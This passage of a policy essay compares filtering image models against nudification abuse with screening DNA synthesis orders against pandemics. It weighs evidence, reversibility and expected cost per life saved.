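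| Question | Filtering image models | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the problem? | Well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is | No such pandemic has happened, and its probability is a matter of judgment |
| Does the remedy work? | Filtering can stop models from learning related abilities; the effect on victims is unknown | Plausible, but unproved against determined attackers |
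| Could a test change the decision? | Yes, if abuse continued at the same rate | Yes, if companies missed most test orders |
| Would we see the effect in time? | Probably within a year or two | No, because attacks are too rare |
| Can we undo the harm? | Only partly | No |
| Can we undo the remedy? | Yes, for future models | Yes |
| Does waiting remove the chance to act? | Partly, because unfiltered models stay in circulation | Yes, if an attack comes first |
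| Does it help if we are wrong about the problem? | Hardly relevant, since the harm is certain | Yes, against attackers who don't use AI |

For nudification, the answers favour acting now and measuring the results. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues think the science of preventing image-based abuse is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt it. But a rule for new models would not affect the models people have already downloaded. If 70% of the abuse came from those, even a perfect rule would prevent at most 30% of it at first. A government would then need a second remedy, such as action against websites that offer nudification.

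The case for DNA screening depends more on guesses. Suppose screening costs $100 million a year, the annual chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and an attack would kill 10 million people. If screening prevented 5% of attacks, it would save 500 lives a year in expectation, at $200,000 each. A rich country might well pay that for its safety, but a donor who can save a life with bed nets for $5,000 should choose the nets. If an attack would instead kill a billion people, screening would cost $2,000 per life, and the donor should choose screening.

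Both answers depend on the 5% estimate. Inspectors could improve it by placing test orders and counting how many the companies catch. If companies missed half of the orders, a government would know it needed better screening, but even if they caught every order, the test wouldn't show how many attackers would find another way to get the DNA.
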